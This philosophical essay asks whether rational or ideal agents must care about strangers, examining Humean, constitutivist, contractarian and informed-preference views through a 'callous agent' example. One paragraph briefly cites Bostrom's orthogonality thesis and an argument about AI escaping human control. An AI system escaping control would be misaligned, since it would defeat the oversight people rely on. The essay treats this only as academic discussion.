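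Bradley and Stefánsson find a related tension. If the goodness levels are fixed propositions, Broome's formula gives A the same value before and after the person learns that A is true, but on Jeffrey's scale the value falls to zero. They resolve this by letting the levels shift with the person's desirabilities while keeping the ranking of worlds from better to worse fixed. A realist can accept this, since realists are committed to facts about which outcomes are better but need not be committed to a particular zero point.

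### A link between two states of mind

The philosopher Graham Oddie called Lewis's argument "a massive problem for realism about value". It is a problem for a realist who also thinks a rational person's desires must match their evaluative beliefs in the way Lewis's formula describes. Other realists, such as Brink, never accepted that link.

The problem also arises for anti-realists. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the proof works equally well if "A is good" means "A would satisfy my considered desires", provided a person can be unsure whether it would. If the proof showed that there are no facts about what is good, the same steps would show that there are no facts about what would satisfy anyone's considered desires. The proof rules out only an exact match between one sort of belief and one sort of desire, whatever the belief is about.

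The callous agent can't use the proof as a justification either. The stranger's death may still give everyone decisive reason to prefer the bruise, even if no formula connects believing this with having that preference. The proof also doesn't cover an agent who is certain that the death is worse, because nothing the agent learns would change that certainty. Lewis's argument therefore doesn't refute the more modest rule that anyone certain that one outcome is better than another must prefer the better one.

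A Humean may still reject the modest rule and ask why a passion should have to conform to a belief. The most promising reply is that preferring an outcome one judges to be worse is a conflict like the one in Scanlon's dentist example, which many people find irrational even without a settled view about moral facts.

Even so, a callous agent could satisfy both the modest rule and Broome's. Suppose the agent believes that a world with the bruise has a goodness of 0, a world with the stranger's death has 90, and a world where nobody is hurt has 100. Dividing by 100 gives the callous agent's utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1. This agent wants each outcome exactly as much as they believe it to be good, so any fault must be in the belief.

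## Does being an agent at all commit one to caring about others?

A realist can say that the callous agent's belief about goodness is false, but only if there are facts about value that hold whatever the agent thinks. Some philosophers try to do without such facts by arguing that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to caring about other people, so the callous agent is breaking their own commitment. Philosophers call a theory constitutivist if it derives people's reasons from what it is to be an agent.

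### From tomorrow to other people

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel begins with prudence. If someone is going to Italy on holiday and will have a reason to speak Italian there, they have a reason to learn it now, even if they don't yet feel like it. Nagel objects that if reasons came only from present desires, a person might have no reason to prepare for something they know they will want. They might even have a reason to start something they know they will want to undo. He thinks a person who reasons this way treats their later self as less real than their present one, and that people who ignore each other's interests make the same mistake. His argument runs roughly as follows:

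1. A person's later self is as real as their present self, and other people are as real as they are.
2. Someone who accepts that a future pain will give them a reason to act when it comes, but denies that it gives them any reason now, treats their later self as less real.
3. So a reason that holds at one time holds at every time.
4. Someone who accepts that their own pain gives them a reason to act, but denies that another person's pain does, treats the other person as less real.
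5. So a reason that holds for one person holds for everyone.

The argument depends mainly on steps 2 and 4, and Nagel defends the fourth with a question parents ask children, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Suppose the callous agent lay dying and a passer-by walked on to avoid a bruise. If the agent would resent this, the agent thinks a dying person's need gave the passer-by a reason to stop. The agent would then have the same reason if their positions were reversed. This is a good argument against most selfish people, who would resent being left to die. But a consistently callous agent would dislike being left to die but not resent it, and would think the passer-by had no more reason to stop than the agent would have had.

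To rule out the callous agent's preference, the argument also needs its full conclusion, that every reason holds equally for everyone. If that is true, the bruise cannot count for more than the death just because it is the agent's own. The agent can accept the weaker conclusion that other people's pain gives *some* reason to act, since the agent would rather nobody died and gives the stranger's life a little weight. Nagel later gave up the claim that all reasons hold equally for everyone.

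Humeans answer the argument about prudence by saying that most people *now* want their futures to go well. The holidaymaker learns Italian because of a present desire to enjoy the trip. In *Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter on this argument, Piper notes that if my future self is as much a part of my life as Nagel says, my future interests are already among my present ones. A present desire to secure those interests can then explain how they move me now.

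Nagel replies that the Humean cannot then pick which present desires count. Suppose someone wants today to eat a persimmon tomorrow, but knows that the desire will be gone by then. Nagel thinks it would clearly be irrational to buy one because of that desire. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) argues that the Humean can accept that both prudent and imprudent desires give reasons. This seems a small problem for the Humean here, since few people would base a theory of reason on the persimmon case.

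MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, gives a fuller Humean reply. He argues that a rational person never has to serve present and future values at the same time. If replacing an old value serves that value, or at least does it no harm, the person may replace it, and the old value then no longer gives them a reason to act. If the value will be replaced as they grow up, whatever they do, they should serve each value while they have it. Future desires can still matter now as facts to plan around. For example, someone who most wants a very demanding career, but expects to be overcome later by a desire for children, may do better to train for a less demanding one.

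This explains a lot of prudent behaviour, but it doesn't cover someone who has no present concern for their future and whose later wants won't interfere with any present project. MacIntosh accepts this, and thinks that demanding more prudence would disrespect the person's present reasons. Anyone who can't accept that could adopt Sobel's Reasons Transfer Principle, which supports prudence without requiring altruism. To rule out this position, Nagel has to show that ignoring other people's reasons amounts to doubting that those people are real. But the callous agent doesn't doubt that the stranger is real, or that dying would be as bad for the stranger as it would be for the agent.

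### From my ends to everyone's

Korsgaard accepts that consistency alone won't get from one person's reasons to another's. I can be made to admit that your desires give you reasons just as mine give me reasons, but I may still have no reason to help you. She therefore adds an argument about what reasons are. In outline, she argues:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. While they are reflecting, they can't act until they have an answer.
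2. They answer by relying on some idea of who they are, such as a parent, a doctor or a friend, that makes their lives seem worth living.
3. People can give up particular roles, but they need some such idea of themselves to have any reasons. They need it because they are reflective beings, which is what Korsgaard means by their humanity.
4. So anyone who treats a role as a source of reasons must also value their own humanity.
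5. Reasons are essentially public, so anyone who values their own humanity must value everyone's.

The callous agent can accept the first two steps, because Korsgaard allows that someone might see themselves simply as the steward of their own interests. The fourth step is less secure. Medicine is valuable only because people fall ill, but it doesn't follow that illness is valuable. Similarly, my ends might matter only because I am a reflective being who cares about them, but it doesn't follow that I must value being one. Korsgaard will say that illness merely makes medicine useful, whereas people confer value on their ends by choosing them. But a Humean doesn't think that choosing an end confers value on it, only that people want things and act accordingly.

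For the fifth step, Korsgaard relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that no language could be understandable to only one person. A word has a meaning only if someone can use it wrongly, and she thinks this requires a relation between someone who lays down a rule and someone who follows it. She thinks reasons are like meanings, so nobody's reasons can be wholly private.

This may show that other people must be able to *understand* my reasons, but the argument requires that they *share* them. A chess player understands why her opponent should take her queen, but she has no reason to help him do it. The callous agent can likewise understand why the stranger wants to live. If Korsgaard's argument succeeded, it would probably count against the agent's preference, since it is hard to see how someone could value another person's humanity and let them die to avoid a bruise. But she gives no general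 account of how to settle conflicts between the claims of humanity and a person's other commitments.

### Can a Humean even require the means?

Korsgaard's other argument challenges a rule that most Humeans take for granted, that people should take the means to their ends. The argument builds on her complaint that Hume leaves people no way to break this rule. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, concludes that the rule cannot be the only requirement of practical reason. Her argument goes like this:

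1. A rule can guide people only if they can break it.
2. To break the rule about means, a person must have an end and still fail to pursue it.
3. So having an end must involve more than wanting something most. The person must be committed to the end as something they have reason to pursue.
4. Such a commitment makes sense only if there are requirements about which ends to adopt.

If Korsgaard is right, a Humean who accepts a requirement to take the means must also accept that reason requires certain ends. But a person can violate that requirement without believing that the end is worth pursuing. Suppose a man decides to take revenge on a colleague even though he thinks revenge is pointless. He might plan it carefully, showing a skill that Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, calls cleverness. Or he might forget to find out where the colleague works, which is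 a mistake about means even though he never thought the end was worth pursuing. Like Korsgaard, Wallace thinks that a person is required to take the means to an end only if they have chosen it, not if they merely desire it. But a person can choose an end without endorsing it.

In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay offers the Humean a more radical reply, denying that there is any rule of reason requiring people to take the means to their ends. He argues that it must be reasonable to expect people to comply with such a requirement, and possible for them to violate it. He finds that each version he considers, including Korsgaard's, fails at least one of these conditions. On his view, reason works out what would satisfy a person's desires, and what the person ought to do depends on those desires and the facts, without any further command of reason.

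This reply works for an extreme Humean, but a moderate Humean wants to say that violating transitivity is irrational whatever a person desires. That requirement doesn't depend on desire, which is what Finlay is trying to avoid, and Korsgaard can ask the moderate where it comes from. Even so, the moderate could accept her conclusion that some ends are required and still hold that the callous agent's preferences are rational, because the required ends might include one's own safety but not other people's. Korsgaard still needs the argument about humanity to show that the required ends extend to other people.

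### Ideal agents

Michael Smith thought he could get moral reasons from the idea of a fully rational person. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued as follows:

1. Something is worth wanting if everyone whose beliefs and desires were beyond reasoned criticism would want it.
2. When people argue well about ethics, their beliefs about what is worth wanting become more coherent and unified, and their desires change to match.
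3. In the end they would all agree.

Smith needed agreement among all *possible* people whose desires were beyond criticism, not just among actual people. If every living person happened to want nothing but pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, because people who wanted something else could have existed instead.

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now says that this argument fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each listens carefully to the other, revises their views until they fit together, and finds grounds for rejecting the other's starting points. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon concludes that right and wrong depend on principles people could justify to one another. If ideal reasoners all agree, at least one of them must have started from a bad premise, but we can't say which without already knowing what is worth wanting.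 Smith once blamed such disagreements on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he couldn't identify either fault without assuming the answer.

His new argument begins with a kind of thing, an agent, that comes with its own standard. A parasite lives off its host, so some parasites are better than others *as parasites*, whatever anyone thinks of parasites. Agents find out about the world and act to satisfy their desires, so Smith thinks they can be ranked too. He continues:

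1. An ideal agent does what they have most reason to do, and does so robustly, meaning that they would still do it if circumstances were different.
2. On a Humean view, this is fragile. An ideal agent's future self might want something else and undo their work, or other people might get in the way.
3. It is less fragile if every ideal agent wants everyone to have the abilities that agents need, and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them. Smith calls these the desires to help and not to interfere.
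4. The best account of an ideal agent is the one that makes ideal agents most robust, if it is otherwise as simple and explains as much.
5. What a person has reason to do depends on what their ideal counterpart would want them to do.
6. So everyone has reason to help and not to interfere, whatever they happen to want.

A Humean might suggest that an ideal agent could be lucky enough to live among people with compatible desires, or powerful enough to dominate them. Smith replies that an agent who depends on luck or power is still fragile. He thinks anyone who lacked the desire not to interfere would be open to criticism for it, and could still act well by using self-control. He imagines an agent who pinches himself whenever he notices that he isn't moved by what he has most reason to do, and the pain makes his desires match his reasons again.

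Smith's argument limits a utility function in only two ways and leaves people free to want anything else they like. In this respect he has moved closer to the Humean. He no longer minds that desires outside morality are arbitrary, because that lets people decide how to live. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) restates the two limits as moral principles that people must weigh against each other.

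The fourth step is the weak point. I would want *other* people not to interfere with me, since that makes it easier to do what I have reason to do, but it is harder to see why *my* wanting to help them should be part of being a good agent. Parasites would also be more secure if they all left one another's hosts alone, but a tapeworm that crowds out its rivals is not a worse tapeworm. Smith can answer that parasites don't have reasons, whereas in describing ideal agents we have to settle what everyone's reasons are at once. But robustness seems an odd way to settle that, because an agent who had reason to do only very easy things would do them even more robustly.

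If the argument works, letting a stranger die destroys every ability the stranger has as an agent, while a bruise hardly affects the callous agent's abilities. The callous agent also wants to help, but Smith requires a "suitably strong" desire. He concedes that his argument leaves the weights of the reasons very vague, and suggests that people may have to agree on social rules to make them more precise. Vague weights might be enough to condemn someone who prefers a stranger's death to a bruise, but they would not show how large a sacrifice must be before someone may refuse to make it.

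### Why be an agent?

Suppose one of these arguments does show that agents must care about others. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines someone who grants that nobody counts as an agent without the aims the constitutivist describes, but who is happy to be a *shmagent*, a being just like an agent except that it lacks those aims. Enoch compares agency with chess. The rules explain why a player should try to checkmate the other king, but they give no reason to someone who doesn't want to play, or who would rather play a similar game with different rules.

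Constitutivists often reply that agency, unlike chess, is not optional. Anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already looking for a reason to do one thing rather than another, which is what agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to care about winning it. A person could play half-heartedly and under protest. Enoch seems right, since prisoners can't leave prison, and that alone gives them no reason to follow its rules.

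A better reply, which Paakkunainen (2018) gives in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, is that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Similarly, pain may give people reasons to avoid hot stoves even if there is no reason to be a creature that feels pain. In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Matthew Silverstein likewise argues that both sides have overestimated Enoch's objection because they have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from. But Paakkunainen points out that answering the objection doesn't show that any constitutivist theory is true.

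Enoch's question of why one should be an agent is most useful as a test of how much a theory builds into the word "agent". If an agent is just someone who forms beliefs and acts on preferences, the callous agent is one, and so is anyone who asks why they should be one, but it doesn't follow that agents must care about strangers. If the definition includes caring about strangers, the callous agent doesn't qualify and can fairly ask why that matters. Smith tries to avoid the problem by making concern for others part of being an *ideal* agent. The callous agent is then a real but defective agent, and the question becomes why anyone should want to be a good example of an agent. Smith answers that a person's reasons just are what their ideal counterpart would want for them. A Humean is less likely to accept this than any other part of his theory, at least when the ideal counterpart has desires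 the person doesn't share.

A separate question is whether highly capable minds could exist without any concern for others. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any final goal could in principle go with more or less any level of intelligence. He warns against assuming that very capable AI systems would share human values. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He says the thesis could be true even if moral facts would motivate any fully rational being, because a superb planner might lack some other part of rationality. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the thesis is plausible only for this narrow kind of intelligence, while the argument that AI could escape human control relies on a more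 general kind, which they think would include the ability to reflect on goals. A realist or a constitutivist can agree with Bostrom about which agents are possible. Smith claims that an agent with no concern for others would be defective, which leaves open whether somebody could build one.

### Morals for people who want anything

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier lets people prefer anything, as long as their preferences are coherent and considered. He tries to show that even people who care nothing for each other have reason to accept moral limits on what they do, because everyone does better with the limits than without them.

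Suppose two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and each needs the other's help to bring in the harvest. A farmer gains 3 units by getting help and loses 1 by giving it. Each cell lists the first farmer's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second farmer helps | Second farmer does not help |
|---|---|---|
| First farmer helps | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First farmer does not help | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other farmer does, each saves 1 unit by not helping. If both reason this way, both get 0, although both could have had 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise whenever people want different things, even if neither is selfish. One farmer might want the money for an orphanage and the other for a cathedral.

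Gauthier's solution is for people to become what he calls constrained maximisers. They cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return, and with nobody else. His argument has four steps:

1. Rational people do as well as they can by their own preferences.
2. Others can often tell who is a constrained maximiser, so constrained maximisers get more chances to cooperate and do better overall.
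3. If it is rational to be disposed to cooperate, it is rational to cooperate when the time comes.
4. So it is rational to keep fair agreements, even when breaking them would pay.

The second step depends on how well people can judge each other's intentions. Suppose two constrained farmers recognise each other 80% of the time, an unconstrained farmer fools a constrained one 20% of the time, and nobody helps otherwise. If half of all farmers are constrained, a constrained farmer can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 1, or 0.7 units, from a meeting. An unconstrained farmer can expect 0.5 × 0.2 × 3, or 0.3. But if only one farmer in ten is constrained, the constrained farmer can expect to lose 0.02 units and the unconstrained one to gain 0.06. With these figures, a constrained farmer does better than an unconstrained one only when more than one farmer in six is constrained. Smith objects that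 Gauthier's theory therefore implies that many normal adults, whose intentions are hard to judge, have no moral obligations.

The third step is the most controversial. Once their own harvest is in, the first farmer saves a unit by staying home when the second farmer's turn comes. Parfit argued that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. If an armed robber threatened a man's children to make him open a safe, it might be rational for the man to take a drug that made him temporarily mad, so that threats no longer worked on him. What he did while mad would still be irrational. The same might be true of a farmer who keeps a promise that is no longer in the farmer's interest.

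MacIntosh tries to avoid this by having the farmer change their *preferences*. If others will help only someone who really wants to keep agreements, the farmer's present preferences give the farmer a reason to acquire that desire. Keeping the promise then serves the farmer's preferences at the time. But MacIntosh also applies this reasoning to a leader who wants to prevent harm and can deter a nuclear attack only by coming to want revenge. If deterrence fails, the new desire justifies a retaliation that kills millions for no benefit. Many people would take this as a reason to agree with Parfit that a useful disposition can lead to irrational acts.

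Gauthier's approach can still give the callous agent a reason to rescue strangers. Suppose the agent assigns their own death a utility of −1,000, and that on a dangerous mountain path each traveller has a 1% chance of needing rescue and a 1% chance of being the only person who can rescue someone else, which would leave the rescuer with a bruise. If all travellers agree to rescue one another, the agent gains about 1,001 units in the first case and loses 0.9 in the second. The expected gain is about 10 units and the expected loss is 0.009, so the agent should agree. If Gauthier is right, the agent should also keep the agreement when a stranger needs help. The agent would still *prefer* the stranger's death to the bruise, so the theory limits what the agent does but does not imply that anything is wrong with the agent's utility function.

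The agent gains from agreeing to help strangers only because a stranger might one day rescue it. Suppose the stranger on the path is permanently paralysed, has no money, and will never be able to help anyone. Helping gives the agent a utility of 0 and walking on gives 0.9, whatever the stranger does or promises. Agreeing to help strangers like this would lower the agent's utility and bring it nothing in return, so there is no bargain to make. There would be one if the stranger had a rich sister who would pay the agent enough to raise the utility of helping above 0.9. The agent might also help if other travellers refused to cooperate with anyone who abandoned the helpless, but then the stranger's life would depend on what those travellers happened to want.

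Gauthier accepts that animals, unborn people and those with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. He adds a rule, the Lockean proviso, that forbids people to improve their own position by making others worse off than they would have been with no interaction. But he defends the rule as a condition on fair bargaining, so it is unclear why the callous agent should observe it toward someone with whom no bargain is possible. Even if the agent did, the proviso would only stop the agent from pushing the stranger off the path. The agent could still let a stranger who had already fallen die, because walking by would leave the stranger no worse off than if the agent had never been there.

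## Can bad preferences be set aside without a theory of what is good?

Gauthier accepts any preferences that are coherent and considered. Other philosophers and economists find this too permissive, but they don't want to say, as realists do, that some things are worth wanting regardless of what anyone wants. They still use preferences as the standard, but they don't accept all of them as they are.

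A theorist can set aside bad preferences by correcting them, which means working out what the person would want if they knew more. Or the theorist can leave the preferences unchanged and count only some of them when adding everyone's together to judge what would be best for all. According to *Human Welfare* in the London Review of Books, Sen and Williams, who edited the collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*, call both "idealisation". But a person with a false belief needs correcting even if nobody else is affected, whereas a wish can be left out of the total even though the person who has it may have made no mistake.

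### Facts, repeated and vivid

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed the best-known test for correcting preferences in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Hume had accepted that a passion based on a false belief fades when the person gives up the belief. Brandt goes further, because he thinks people acquire many desires by association rather than from a belief. A child bitten by a dog may grow up with an aversion to all dogs. Thinking often and clearly about how most dogs behave might weaken that aversion.

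Brandt calls his test cognitive psychotherapy, though Sennett warns in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that it is not an actual school of therapy. The person takes something they want for its own sake and repeatedly confronts the desire with the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. Nobody may influence them through prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments, or by inducing a special state such as relaxation. Brandt calls the desire irrational if it would not survive this process, and by "rational" he means only "not irrational".

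In a later paper, summarized in Fehige and Wessels's *Preferences* (1998), Brandt lists defects that such reflection might expose. A preference may come from a passing state, as when a hungry shopper wants six pies. It may come from an abnormal case, as with a fear of dogs, or from a teacher's suggestions. The person may also have overlooked something unpleasant about what they want.

Some callous people would fail Brandt's test. One might have grown up among strangers who cheated and beat people, and learned not to care what happened to strangers in general. Repeated reminders that most strangers are nothing like that might bring some concern back. Another might think the stranger will feel nothing, when in fact the death will be slow and painful. But the callous agent in the running example has made no such mistake. If that agent still has the preference after picturing the death any number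 of times, Brandt must call it rational.

Brandt expects benevolence to survive the test in people who have it, because children acquire sympathy so early. He admits the test may not produce it in someone thoroughly self-interested. This matters later in his book, where he argues that fully rational people would choose to live under a utilitarian moral code. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* attributes that choice mainly to benevolence these people already had, not to the test.

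Sennett's main complaint is that the test is too lenient on deep-rooted desires. Brandt accepts that a desire learned firmly in childhood may resist any amount of information, and that it then counts as rational. So an alcoholic who has lost his family and his job, knows exactly why, and still craves drink has a rational craving. Callousness raises the same problem. Two people may have identical utility functions, though one became indifferent to others last year and the other in early childhood. If information would change only the first, then only the first is irrational by this test, and it is odd that the more hardened person counts as rational.

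Sennett suggests a third category. Desires that the facts would weaken are irrational, those that the facts would create or strengthen are rational, and those that the facts would not affect are neither. This seems an improvement, and it is close to Hume's remark that the understanding can neither justify nor condemn a passion that involves no false belief. It also means that the callous agent's desires, if the facts really have no effect on them, are neither rational nor irrational.

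### How vivid is vivid?

The result may depend on what "vivid" means. If it means attending to every detail, the agent can do that coldly, as a pathologist might. If it means imagining the stranger's pain from the inside, the agent will probably feel some distress. On Brandt's own account of how people acquire desires, repeatedly feeling distress while thinking of the death could create an aversion to it, in which case the procedure would be training the agent as well as informing them.

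Brandt excludes artificially induced feelings, but it is unclear whether this distress is artificial. One could argue that someone who imagines agony and feels nothing hasn't grasped what agony is. That is plausible for one's own pain but less so for other people's, since a torturer may understand very well what the victim feels and enjoy it for that reason.

Fehige and Wessels, who think that morality is essentially all about preferences, say that philosophers don't agree on what it takes to represent something fully. They see nothing wrong with choosing a concept of preference so that a theory gives plausible results. But if a theorist stipulates that nobody has fully represented a stranger's death until they mind it more than a bruise, the callous agent fails by definition, and the definition contains the judgement about what matters that the test was meant to replace. Parfit found the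 same problem with the claim that nobody who thinks *clearly* could prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch.

Repetition can also reduce sympathy. Someone who sees deaths every week at work may come to feel less at each one. If a kind person's concern for strangers faded after the hundredth vivid account of a road accident, Brandt would have to call that concern irrational. So his test doesn't reliably favour kindness, and nobody can say in advance which feelings will survive it.

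### Informed preferences

John Harsanyi, an economist best known for his work on game theory, wanted a similar correction without the therapy. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he defines a person's *informed* preferences as those they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. For example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, which he believes is best, although only medicine A will help. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A. Most economists build a utility function from actual preferences, but Harsanyi thinks ethics and welfare economics should use informed ones because they show a person's real interests.

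Harsanyi rejects Brandt's test because of cases like addiction. Suppose a drug addict concludes, after careful thought, that he would be much better off without the habit, but the vivid reflection that Brandt's test relies on fails to remove the craving. Harsanyi asks why the addict should let "an arbitrary psychological procedure" settle the matter when he could try medication or hypnosis. For Harsanyi, the addict's considered judgement determines what he really prefers. By the same rule, he gives full weight to unusual preferences such as Freud's, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly.

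Loeb (1995) quotes a variant by the philosopher Peter Railton, on which a person's good is what they would want *themselves* to want if they were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without error. An informed addict might still crave the drug but wish that his ordinary self did not. An informed callous agent might likewise wish to be kinder, perhaps because kind people have more friends, but might also be content to stay callous.

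Harsanyi leaves out some preferences that a person seems to have, which he calls spurious. A man who washes his hands dozens of times a day is giving way to a compulsion, and somebody who has talked himself into a fashionable taste may not have the taste at all. Harsanyi also treats a preference for counting blades of grass as spurious because, he argues, the more pointless a preference looks, the more likely it is to come from a disturbance. This is a sensible rule for guessing about actual people, but it can't show that someone who *really* preferred counting grass would be mistaken. It also gives little reason to set aside callous preferences, which are all too easy to understand.

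We can't observe what somebody would want if they knew more, so Harsanyi infers it from their other preferences and from what well-informed people want. If nearly everyone who knows about some benefit values it highly, a person with no interest in it would probably value it too once they knew more. Nearly everyone who understands what a death is prefers a bruise, which is some evidence that an actual person who prefers the death has missed something. This is no longer evidence if we stipulate that the agent knows the facts and has used them.

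### What makes friendship good

Harsanyi presents his view as a modified version of Hume's. He agrees that reason by itself is inert, and that once the facts are settled, a person's psychological drives determine what they desire. He thinks he departs from Hume in holding that desires depend crucially on factual assumptions, which reason supplies, and that reason can help a person find ends worth pursuing, as well as means, by showing which options have intrinsically desirable features.

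Harsanyi's departure from Hume is smaller than it sounds, because Hume also let the facts change what people want. Harsanyi says that which features count as desirable, and how much, depends on a person's own attitudes, which come from temperament, experience and social influence. A concert-goer can learn through reason that one programme contains more Schubert, but can't be reasoned into liking Schubert. So the ends that Harsanyi thinks reason can recommend still depend on a person's passions, and a callous agent who has the facts right gets no new advice.

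Scanlon objects that a person's well-being depends on *substantive goods*, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, and that people want these things because they see that they are good. Harsanyi replies that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who had no wish for company and couldn't enjoy it, even if they understood that allies are useful. He thinks such things are valuable to human beings because people have basic desires for them, and that people largely share these desires because they share a biology. He complains that Scanlon rejects this explanation and offers no other.

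But Scanlon could accept what Harsanyi says about the solitary creatures by holding that friendship is good only for beings who can enjoy it. They disagree about a lonely man who could enjoy having friends, knows this, and after full reflection still doesn't want any. Scanlon can say that the man is missing something good. Harsanyi will suspect that the man is badly informed or has some special difficulty with people, but if neither is true, Harsanyi must say that the man is missing nothing.

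Harsanyi allows only two standards for criticising a preference: the person's own informed preferences and other people's morally protected interests. He imagines Peter, who could become a good mathematician or a good historian and chooses history. An observer may say that Peter has misjudged his talents or his chances of a job. For Harsanyi, telling Peter that mathematics is intrinsically more valuable is not a criticism if Peter doesn't want to choose on that basis. The callous agent's preferences meet the first standard as easily as Peter's do, so an observer can criticise them only by the second.

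### A thousand onlookers

In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), Harsanyi calls the Bayesian postulates of rationality, which lead to maximising expected utility, "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions. He also used such axioms to argue for utilitarianism. He proved in 1955 that if everyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, the ranking of what is best for society satisfies them too, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is, then the social ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities.

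To give everyone equal weight, we also need a way to compare different people's utilities, since their scales have no common unit. Harsanyi suggests imagining oneself in each person's position *with that person's attitudes*, setting one's own aside as far as possible. He admits that nobody can do this perfectly, but compares the effort to that of a historian with strong political opinions who tries to be fair to the past.

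Suppose we have made such comparisons and found that a person who suffers an hour of severe pain loses 100 units. Each onlooker in a crowd would mildly enjoy watching, and would gain 0.2 units compared with staying at home.

- With 100 onlookers, the total is 100 × 0.2 − 100 = −80, so the pain makes things worse.
- With 500, the gain and the loss are equal.
- With 1,000, the total is 1,000 × 0.2 − 100 = +100, and the sum recommends the pain.

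The axioms allow this. Each onlooker can be consistent and well informed, and none needs to care very much. Correcting mistakes won't help either, because the onlookers know the pain is real and have come to see it.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, another utilitarian who built his theory on preferences, was willing to count malicious preferences like any others. He said of the Roman arena that a good utilitarian would have put on chariot races instead. If a race gives each onlooker 0.15 units and hurts nobody, 1,000 onlookers gain 150 units, which is more than the net 100 from the pain. This is good practical advice, but each onlooker still gains 0.05 units more from the pain than from the race, so with more than 2,000 onlookers the pain again produces the higher total.

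Harsanyi would not count the onlookers' enjoyment at all. In his chapter in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he excludes what he lists as "sadism, envy, resentment or malice" from the social sum, so the total is −100 however large the crowd grows. His rule still allows many people's pleasure to outweigh one person's pain when the pleasure is not of these kinds. Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, who is trapped in a television transmitter and suffers painful shocks that nobody can stop without interrupting a football match. The viewers bear Jones no ill will, so their pleasure counts, and with enough viewers the total is higher if he is left there.

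The callous agent isn't malicious either, so Harsanyi has no reason to exclude its preference, and he doesn't need to. If the bruise lowers the agent's utility by 1 unit and death lowers the stranger's by 50,000, total utility is 49,999 units higher when the agent accepts the bruise. So he can count the agent's preference in full and still say that letting the stranger die is the worse outcome.

### Other people's shares

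The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished *personal* preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, from *external* preferences, which are about what other people should get. He would not count external preferences, even generous ones. If many people want a scarce medicine to go to a white patient rather than to a black patient who needs it more, counting their wishes makes the black patient's treatment depend on how much others respect him. If people who never swim want the town to build a pool because they admire swimmers, counting their wishes gives each swimmer's wish extra support that a theatre-goer's wish does not get, which Dworkin calls a form of double counting.

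H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody counts twice in the second case. The swimmer's wish and the admirer's each count once, and leaving out the admirer's would treat the admirer as less than an equal. Hart seems right about the counting. Dworkin later developed a better argument, about racists who want some people's preferences to count for less. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences count equally, so they would contradict themselves if they gave weight to the racists' view that this is false. This argument doesn't require a list of vices or a theory of the good. But it doesn't obviously apply to the onlookers, who may agree that the victim's pain counts as much as anyone's and still enjoy watching it.

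Harsanyi moved toward Dworkin's position. In the paper on substantive goods, he says that the social sum should omit all external preferences, not only hostile ones. The callous agent's mild wish that the stranger live and the considerate agent's far stronger one are both external. Without these wishes, each agent is indifferent between the stranger's death and nobody being hurt, and ranks the bruise last. The exclusion therefore removes what made one agent callous and the other considerate. The sum still favours the stranger, because the stranger's own wish to live is personal.

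Robert Goodin, a political theorist, calls this kind of exclusion laundering. In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), he distinguishes filters on what goes into a social decision from filters on what comes out. Laundering is the first kind, since it removes objectionable preferences before the rest are added up. A bill of rights filters what comes out by forbidding certain results however many people want them. Dworkin relied on rights because he doubted that a government could separate external preferences from personal ones in practice.

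Goodin argues that people launder some of their preferences themselves. If someone feels spite but wishes they didn't, an official who ignores the spite is following that person's own preference about their preferences. People who have to defend their wishes in public also tend to keep the nastier ones to themselves. This is a good answer for anyone who is ashamed of what they want, but it gives the official no grounds for ignoring the preferences of an onlooker who feels no shame and is happy to say so.

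### Whose goodwill?

Applying Harsanyi's first rule requires deciding which preferences are malicious, and we can't tell this from a ranking of outcomes. The subjects who paid to make a luckier stranger poorer in Andreoni and Miller's experiment may have been envious, or they may have thought the division unfair. Both motives can lead to the same choices, and a theorist who excludes only the envious preferences is relying on a view about what justice is. Excluding all external preferences avoids sorting good motives from bad, but the theorist then has to explain why a wish about somebody else's life should count for nothing, and that looks like another moral view.

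Harsanyi's own earlier writing makes the difficulty worse. In a passage that Heath (1988) quotes, he says that a sympathetic observer must judge an action's effects on people by *their* attitudes and preferences, and he connects this with the rule that we should treat others as we want them to treat us. By that standard, stopping the show is a loss for a sadist. The economist Peter Hammond is more open about the ethical judgment involved. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, Hammond (1992) defines a person's welfare as whatever ought to guide decisions that affect only that person. How far their tastes and desires bear on it "becomes an ethical question", as he thinks it should.

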